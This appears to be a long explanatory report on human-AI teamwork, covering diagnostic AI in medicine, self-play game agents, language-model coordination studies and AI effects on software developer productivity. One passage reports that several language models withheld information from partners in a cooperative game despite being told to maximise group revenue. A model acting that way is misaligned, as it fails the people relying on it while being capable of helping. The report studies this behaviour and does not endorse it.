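But the AI and the radiologist may both have reacted to the same shadow. Among patients with such a shadow, the AI might flag the sick only twice as often as the healthy. The correct probability of disease is then 67%, but a radiologist who counts the flag as a separate opinion could end up at 90%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct their tendency to give it too little weight, but it would make this double counting worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct both errors, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist using the AI.

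### When a doctor with AI beats the AI

Suppose a doctor forms an opinion and then sees the AI's. When they disagree and the AI is right, the doctor accepts its answer with probability *q*. When they disagree and the AI is wrong, the doctor accepts its answer with probability *s*. The accuracy of the team is then:

P(both right) + P(only AI right) × *q* + P(only doctor right) × (1 − *s*)

The formula assumes that each case has one right answer, that the doctor keeps any answer the AI agrees with, and that when the two disagree, the doctor picks one of their answers. It therefore leaves out cases where talking with the AI leads the doctor to a diagnosis that neither had at first.

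Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, a doctor is right in 75%, and their errors are independent. Let *q* be 0.4 and *s* be 0.2.

| Situation | Share of cases | Cases the team gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Only AI right | 22.5% | 9.0% |
| Only doctor right | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Both wrong | 2.5% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 82.5% |

The AI raised the doctor's accuracy by 7.5 points, so uplift is positive, but the team is still 7.5 points less accurate than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the doctor must correct its errors more often than they reject its right answers, so 7.5 × (1 − *s*) must be greater than 22.5 × (1 − *q*). Even a doctor who never accepts a wrong answer (*s* = 0) needs a *q* above two thirds. If *s* is 0.2, *q* must exceed 0.73.

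If the doctor can't tell good advice from bad, *q* and *s* are equal, and the team's accuracy is 75% plus 15 points times *q*. Accepting more advice then raises accuracy, but only up to the AI's 90%, which the team reaches when the doctor accepts everything.

How often doctors follow an AI is a poor measure of whether they use it well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracks nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. The drop could mean that they learned to recognise correct flags or that they stopped catching false ones. Patient mortality did not change, although the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

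It also matters whether the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes. If their accuracies stay at 75% and 90% but they are both wrong in 8% of cases instead of 2.5%, the doctor can correct the AI in only 2% of cases, and *q* has to exceed 88% even if *s* is zero. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical case studies in this way and found that teams could outperform either member alone even when doctors were biased towards the AI, provided the two made different errors. It also describes a "dominance trap", in which an AI with a strong advantage makes people less likely to correct it.

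### The average over 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points.

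This is a stricter comparison than uplift. The combinations still did better than people alone on average, so a hospital that needs a doctor involved anyway could gain from AI even in cases that the meta-analysis counts as losses.

People and AI together did better than either alone where people were more accurate to begin with, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. The formula suggests why. If the doctor is right in 90% of cases and the AI in 75%, the doctor can stay at 90% by ignoring the AI. To do better, the doctor only has to be more than three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, as with a *q* of 0.4 and an *s* of 0.1. When the AI is more accurate, a doctor's habit of sticking to their own opinion lowers accuracy.

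Results were also better for creating something, such as a text, than for making decisions, such as a diagnosis. On decision tasks, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But most of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, and an average over so many tasks is a poor predictor of results in any one clinic.

### Medical students who beat the model

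*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run in early 2025, in which students working with GPT-4o did beat GPT-4o alone. Sixty-eight German medical students were randomly assigned to diagnose three written cases of joint and immune disease using either ordinary resources such as Google or those resources plus GPT-4o. The students with GPT-4o first answered without it. They then had to enter the complete case with a standard prompt that asked for five diagnoses with probabilities and explanations. They could ask follow-up questions before answering again.

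The students with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the other group. GPT-4o's own first suggestion was correct in 71.6%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the trial report and separate the rheumatoid arthritis case from the other two.

| Case | Students without AI | GPT-4o alone | Students with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 19 of 34 (55.9%) | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | 18 of 34 (52.9%) |
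| The other two | 14 of 68 (20.6%) | 67 of 68 (98.5%) | 61 of 68 (89.7%) |
| All three | 33 of 102 (32.4%) | 73 of 102 (71.6%) | 79 of 102 (77.5%) |

In each of the first two rows, the students with GPT-4o scored no higher than the better of students alone and GPT-4o alone. They came out ahead overall because students alone were better at one case and GPT-4o alone at the others, and the students with GPT-4o stayed fairly close to whichever was better. This is how complementary strengths are supposed to work, but the lead over GPT-4o alone is only 6 answers out of 102 and depends entirely on one case.

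In that case, GPT-4o reduced the number of students with the right diagnosis from 25 to 18 out of 34. The patient was a 20-year-old woman who had had symptoms for four months, and GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16. Two students asked GPT-4o about the age limit and kept their correct diagnosis.

Among the students without GPT-4o, higher confidence went with more correct answers. After students had used GPT-4o, their confidence was higher but no longer related to whether they were right. This would make it harder for them to know when to overrule the AI.

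Students with GPT-4o did much better than the control group and slightly better than GPT-4o alone, but their lead over the control group is much more certain. The three cases came from public teaching material that GPT-4o may have seen in training, and the students with GPT-4o answered each case twice, which gave them a second look. They also took an average of 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the other students.

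### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern under supervision for a year. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check each visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics.

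AI Consult reads the clinician's notes in the background, without being asked, whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. An earlier version worked only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

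A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

These gains came only after coaching. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as in the other group, which did not see the warnings. Their error rates for diagnosis and treatment were not significantly lower. Penda then sped up the tool, appointed experienced colleagues to explain it and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. In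 terms of the formula, *q* probably rose while the model stayed the same.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped write it. The physicians also judged written records rather than the visits themselves. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, and some of this may reflect better notes instead of better care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not significant.

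A trial designed mainly to measure patients' health followed within days. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

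Expert reviewers again found the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans better. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision to follow or reject the advice justified in only 28.4%. Clinicians in this trial had no extra incentives to use the tool.

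Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it "on any other day". Had she sent the child home without a referral, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later, though one story can't show how often this happens.

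Neither Kenyan study tested GPT-4o alone. They measured how much AI Consult helped clinicians, not whether clinicians using it did better than the AI would have done by itself. That comparison would be difficult to test on real patients.

### Why the results differ

The clinicians' starting skill explains part of the contrast. Medical students without AI got a third of the diagnoses right, and there was one case of the three that none of them solved. Penda's clinical officers made treatment errors in more than half of visits. The US physicians scored 74% without GPT-4, so they had less room to improve. But starting skill can't explain all of it, since GPT-4 alone scored well above those physicians, yet they gained little from using it.

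The interface probably matters too. Roemer and colleagues made every student enter the whole case with a tested prompt, and AI Consult reads the clinician's notes automatically. Both designs remove the need to work out what to ask, which the US physicians had to do in an unfamiliar chat window. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with physicians on diagnostic images, also found that the format of GPT-4's explanations affected the results. But none of the trials above compared a good interface with a bad one while keeping everything else the same.

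Physicians do not always need training in prompting, or at least the task matters too. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial that used the same model, GPT-4, at the same three US institutions and at about the same time as the trial by Goh and colleagues. Its 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing a patient's care, and those with GPT-4 scored at least 6 points higher. Such questions often have several good answers, so a physician can add GPT-4's ideas without deciding whose diagnosis is right. The two trials may not disagree, though, because a 6-point gain lies within the margin of error that Goh and colleagues reported.

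These chatbots are all old now, but a stronger model would not automatically help doctors much. Suppose the AI in the earlier example improved from 90% to 98% accuracy, and the doctor still accepted its answer in 40% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. The team's accuracy would rise only from 82.5% to 84.5%. The team would do better with the stronger AI, but the gap between the AI alone and the team would grow from 7.5 points to 13.5. If the doctor kept the original AI but learned to accept its answer in 60% of the disagreements where it was right, the team would reach 87%.

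## Game-playing partners trained without people

In the example of the doctor and the diagnostic AI, a more accurate AI made the team more accurate, even though the doctor ignored many of its suggestions. Cooperative games are the clearest candidates for the opposite result, where a more capable AI makes the team do worse. In these games, the program plays alongside a person for a shared score instead of giving advice the person can ignore.

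Many of the strongest game programs learn by *self-play*. A program plays a huge number of games with copies of itself, and an algorithm makes the program more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. The method needs no human participants and has produced superhuman players of games such as Go.

### How practice with a copy goes wrong

A program trained without people does no worse when a human opponent plays badly, but a human partner's bad move lowers the score for both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it tries for 8 points, which it can get only if its partner makes the right move, and gets 1 when the partner makes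 the other move.

Even a skilled partner can cause this problem if it follows a different convention from the user's. Self-play searches for the policy, or rule for choosing moves, that gets the highest average score when the program plays with a copy of itself, but the user needs the policy that gets the highest average score when the program plays with a human.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cooks share a kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor. They deliver 10 soups if both walk clockwise and 9 if both walk anticlockwise, because that route is slightly longer. If they walk in opposite directions, they keep colliding and deliver 3.

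| Program | With a copy of itself | With a clockwise person | With an anticlockwise person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Always anticlockwise | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Follows its partner | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The clockwise program scores highest in self-play, so it would be chosen. With an anticlockwise person, it delivers 3 soups, while the program that did worse in self-play delivers 9. More self-play can't fix this, because the clockwise program already has the best possible score with its copy. If half of all people walk each way, the program that follows its partner does best, averaging 8.5 soups against 6.5 and 6 for the other two. But it would rank last in self-play, because two copies of it waste time waiting for each other.

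### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and carry it out on a plate for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, including a cramped one where the cooks easily bump into each other and one where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

The researchers compared three main kinds of agent. The first learned by self-play, and the second learned by playing with a small population of agents that were learning at the same time. To make the third, the researchers recorded people playing together, trained a simple model to imitate them, and then trained an agent to score well when playing with that model.

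The study used a second imitation model, built from separate recordings, as a stand-in for a person. The agents trained without human data scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because the stand-in was a weaker player. Even an agent trained with the stand-in scored lower with it than a pair of self-play agents scored together. But the agent trained on human data came much closer to the score of the agent trained with the stand-in than the two trained without human data did.

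The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained on human data scored significantly higher on average than both the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the population-trained one (*p* < 0.01). It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. These figures exclude games in which participants mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

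The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In one kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it kept moving in one direction and colliding with people until they gave way. People adapted, for example by staying out of the agent's fixed path, which may be why the differences were smaller with people than with the stand-in.

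The ranking of the two agents probably reverses when each plays with a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues don't report that score for the agent trained on human data, but the self-play agent was trained to maximize it and very likely does better. The result also covers only agents that had each learned a single kitchen. The researchers suggest that an agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general habits, closer to those of people.

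### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Good players read more into a hint than its literal meaning, and a pair that learns by self-play can develop a private code. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that their newest card was playable. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

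Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), collected scores from earlier work, including these:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| SAD+AUX (self-play) | 24.0 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (self-play adjusted for unfamiliar partners) | 24.1 | 15.8 |

SAD+AUX scores almost twice as much as Intentional AI when each plays with a copy of itself, but much less when each plays with people. These figures come from different experiments with different players and decks, and Siu and colleagues urge caution in comparing them. For scale, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site.

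Siu and colleagues ran their own experiment with Other-Play and SmartBot, the best rule-based agent at the time. Each of 29 adults played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.709). At most, this suggests that Other-Play loses the lead it has when each agent plays with copies of itself (24.1 against 23.0). Even that is uncertain, because a lead of about one point would have been very hard to detect among 29 people whose scores varied widely.

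The players' opinions were much clearer. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better Hanabi player. Experienced players rated Other-Play considerably lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One player complained that "he just throws it away" after Other-Play failed to act on their hints. Another scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. If people play for enjoyment, Other-Play served them worse despite its higher self-play score.

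A follow-up study with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this preference was not limited to one pair of agents. The score a team achieved only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent, and self-play scores were weak to moderate predictors. The study also found evidence that agents should avoid moves that look irrational to people.

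### Chess with a weaker teammate

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired a strong chess engine with a weak one on the same side of the board. Before every move, a coin flip decided which engine would play it, and the two could not consult. The weak engine was a version of Maia that imitates human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The opposing team paired another Maia with Leela, a superhuman engine trained by self-play.

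The researchers built three replacements for Leela. The first, Tree, searches ahead using only Maia's judgement. Expector considers who might play the next two moves and picks the move with the best average outcome. Attuned is a copy of Leela trained further on games between mixed teams. The table gives each engine's share of points against Leela, counting a draw as half a win.

| Engine | Alone against Leela | With Maia, against Leela and Maia |
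|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.5% | 56.5% |
| Expector | 14.0% | 66.5% |
| Attuned | 12.5% | 55.0% |
| Maia | 0% | 7.5% |

This is the best-measured reversal in these games. Leela easily beats each of the three engines when they play without teammates, but loses to each of them when both sides have a weak teammate. The last row rules out the explanation that any weaker engine would suit Maia better. In a second format, where the strong engine names the type of piece and Maia chooses the move, the three purpose-built engines won again, scoring 55% to 60%.

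Expector's moves lost slightly more winning probability than Leela's, an average of 1.37 percentage points against 1.16. But its teammate's moves lost 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's teammate. Some of that difference came from traps that Expector set for the opposing Maia, which would not help a user who has no opponent. Hamade and colleagues therefore tested a version designed only to help its teammate, and it still beat Leela's team, with 57.0%.

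No people played in these experiments. To get closer to real players, the researchers replaced the general Maia with 23 versions, each trained to imitate one person. Expector, which still relied on a general Maia to predict its teammate, won significantly with 18 of them, although its median score fell to 53.3%. It lost, scoring 44%, when its teammate was a different engine, Stockfish, weakened to Maia's level. Expector had therefore adapted to Maia's style of play and not to weak partners in general.

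### Training with more varied partners

Researchers have since tried to prepare agents for partners they have never met. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a pool of varied partners, and Siu and colleagues describe it as effective with people in Overcooked. But training with partners who vary in skill and habit may not be enough. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained this way ignored its partner's preference for tomato soup and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The paper recommends including partners with human-like preferences in the pool, even when those preferences lower the score.

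*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) addresses the ring-corridor problem more directly by training an agent on several different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, this was the only one of four agents to score higher than an expert human partner (*p* = 0.045). The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small group and one kitchen.

### Language models that have to work with a partner

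Language models learn from human writing, so they start out with human conventions, but they can still fail to coordinate, even with copies of themselves. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave 32 models small mazes to solve. In one condition, a model received two maps, each with about half of the squares hidden, which together showed the whole maze. In another, two copies of the model each got one of the maps and had to talk and agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs.

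In one conversation, two copies of grok-3 gave positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. Stronger models often prevented such confusion. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, stating the starting point and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini, which could also solve the mazes alone, explained only what the symbols meant, and two copies of it working together did much worse. When o3 and GPT-4.1 mini worked together, they covered 77% of the distance to the goal on average if o3 spoke first and 62% if GPT-4.1 mini did.

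These results show a level gap but mostly not a reversal, since larger models and reasoning models tended to do better in pairs too. There were exceptions, such as grok-3, which did worse in pairs than the smaller grok-3-mini. That would be a reversal only if grok-3 was the better solver alone, and its larger size doesn't prove that it was.

The choice of partner also matters. In *GPTNT* (2026), models play a bomb-defusal game in which a "Defuser" depends on instructions from an "Expert". Anthropic's Sonnet succeeded as Defuser in 39.1% of games with a copy of itself as Expert and in 40.9% with Google's Gemini, but in only 20.9% to 32.7% with the other models. Testing Sonnet only with copies of itself would have overstated how well it does with most other partners.

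A model may also understand the task and still not help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) told agents to maximise the group's revenue in a game where senders lost nothing by sharing information. Several widely used models withheld it, although they played almost perfectly when information was shared automatically. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. A small bonus for sharing got the models that had withheld information to cooperate, so this is another case of models not doing something they can do.

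None of these three studies had human partners. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models in a maze where the model could make a move itself or hand it to a partner. The models that solved mazes well alone handed over about 80% of their initial decisions when the partner had the shorter route, and almost none when the partner had no advantage. Command R, the weakest solver, made no such distinction. The more capable models used the partner better, but with only four models this pattern is only suggestive.

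### From games to other work

The coordination failure in Overcooked can occur only when two players must do the task together, more than one convention would work, and training never exposes the program to the user's convention. Where a program can do most of the work alone, its skill may outweigh poor coordination. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may be why mixed teams of people and self-play agents did well in the video game Dota.

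Most office work also allows more communication than these games do. A cook in Overcooked can't tell the agent to walk the other way, whereas someone using a chatbot can give it instructions. But games have fixed rules and a shared score, while a user's purpose may be as hard to infer as the wish for tomato soup. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in real work than in mazes, for example when two coding agents each see only some of a project's files and have to agree on folders, naming and software versions. This is a conjecture, and a shared document or written conventions could make such coordination easier than it was in the maze.

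## Working time and output of software developers

A programmer who uses a coding agent has to write instructions, wait for the code, check it and often repair it. If these steps take longer than the coding they replace, the programmer finishes later even when the agent's code is good.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 developers in early 2025. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and over a million lines long. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers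 could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time.

The researchers defined the tasks before flipping the coin because AI can inflate other measures of output. A developer who writes longer code for the same function, or splits one change into three, looks more productive without getting more done. The recorded time also included time spent on changes that reviewers requested, so a developer could not save time by submitting careless work.

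The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time both kinds took. Developers' impressions of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence that it helps.

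### Where the time went

The researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks, in steps of about ten seconds, to find out how the developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead wrote prompts, waited for output and reviewed it. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote.

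These shares suggest that a faster model would not have eliminated the slowdown. Without waiting, the 119-minute task would still take about 114 minutes. Removing the reviewing and cleaning up as well would reduce it to about 104 minutes, still longer than without AI. These estimates are rough because the recordings cover less than a third of the tasks.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge of how things were done. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task that developers knew best. Such comparisons are speculative because the study had only 16 developers, and the researchers warn against applying the result to small new projects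 or unfamiliar code.

In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. They may have accepted a slower pace in return, although the evidence for this is mixed.

### The tasks missing from the second trial

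METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on over 800 tasks in 143 projects. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks AI probably sped the developers up, possibly by much more than these estimates.

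The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, for fear that the coin flip would mean doing them without AI.

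Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI shortens eight of them to 95 minutes and the other two to 20, which cuts the total from 1,000 minutes to 800, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI shortens most from a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI doesn't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. The estimate also falls if the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

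METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to do tasks without AI. Some didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the average time without AI came out too low.

Recording time also became harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer spends an hour on one task while an agent works on another, recording an hour for each task would count the developer's time twice.

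Most of these problems make AI look less helpful than it was. The shift from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less fits the presumption that more capable systems help their users more. But it can't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the pay and the tools had changed, the developers had more practice, and only 10 of the original 16 took part again.

### More speed than value

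Even a perfect measurement of speed can overstate how much people gain from AI, because they also change which tasks they do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour, when it would have taken a week by hand and isn't important to the project. METR (2026) calls this a "Cadillac task", one that a person does only because AI has made it quick and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. More generally, moving towards tasks that have become quicker is called *task substitution*.

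In an example from METR, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so she could do the same work in six hours. That makes her 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 times as fast on her original tasks.

She still works the full eight hours and produces four documents and eight pull requests. These would have taken 12 hours without AI, so she is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 times as fast on her new mix of tasks. Suppose the value of her day is the square root of documents times pull requests, so more of one is worth less without more of the other. The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or by 41%. The second row of the table shows what happens if a pull request used to take five hours and AI cuts it to one.

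| Time for a pull request | Speed-up on old tasks | Gain in value | Speed-up on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour → ½ hour | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 hours → 1 hour | 67% | 124% | 200% |

The more AI speeds up one kind of work, the further apart these figures are. An engineer who reports how much longer today's work would have taken without AI is giving the figure in the last column. The gain in value lies between the other two figures if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The developers in the first trial didn't know how much AI helped, so in practice the gain in value can fall outside that range.

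Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics or PhD students, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a bigger difference. If an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, that alone makes the week's work 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast, while the research may hardly benefit.

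Both figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views on AI. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but METR's first trial, under way at the time with different people, measured a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. The survey is therefore better evidence that speed gains exceed value gains than of the size of either.

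Records of work with AI avoid some of the problems of relying on people's memory, but they still include low-value tasks. METR collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time the staff spent gave speed-ups of about 1.5 to 13 times.

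METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and found that work they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The person with the highest speed-up ran more than two agents at once on average, and some of the extra tasks may have had little value.

The transcripts also don't cover the rest of the working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. She does 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in 8 hours, a speed-up of 2.5 times. But this is again a speed-up on new tasks. If she had already spent half of her day coding before she used AI, AI would have cut that day's work from eight hours to five, a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

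Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced changes that would have taken an engineer over 24 hours by hand on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently, so Epoch AI also regards its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

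### A company that doubled its pull requests

Some companies count pull requests to measure what they gain from AI. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

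AI was probably responsible for only part of this rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. In their main estimate, AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compared AI users only with developers who had not started yet, gave average increases since adoption of 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but acknowledge that its exact size is uncertain because the company didn't assign AI to developers at random.

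The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas Goodhart's law would predict that developers would split their work into smaller ones to meet the target. The numbers of new features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total number of pull requests. This is good evidence against deliberate padding, but longer code can also be wordier. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers did not measure the value of the added code, and they could not tell how many of the extra bug fixes repaired mistakes that AI had introduced.

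The gain also depended on the age of the project. In projects the company had started since 2022, developers' output rose by 44% after they adopted AI. In older projects it rose by 12%, which was not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown METR found in large, mature projects.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

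The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But developers may keep a change that is hard to maintain. In METR's earlier comparison, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests, so less human review could harm quality more than these figures show.

The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, and He and colleagues think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

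### From code to released software

Besides coding, developing software involves deciding what to build, reviewing the code and preparing it for release. Suppose a new feature takes ten hours, three of which are coding. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the feature takes 8.5 hours, a saving of 15%. If the faster coding also adds 1.5 hours of reviewing, that saving disappears. Even if AI makes coding instant, the other work still takes seven hours, so the developer can finish at most 1.43 times as many features in the same time (10 ÷ 7).

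If coding takes up a share *c* of working time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the same work takes (1 − *c*) + *c*/*s* of the original time. Here, *c* is 0.3 and *s* is 2, which gives 0.85.

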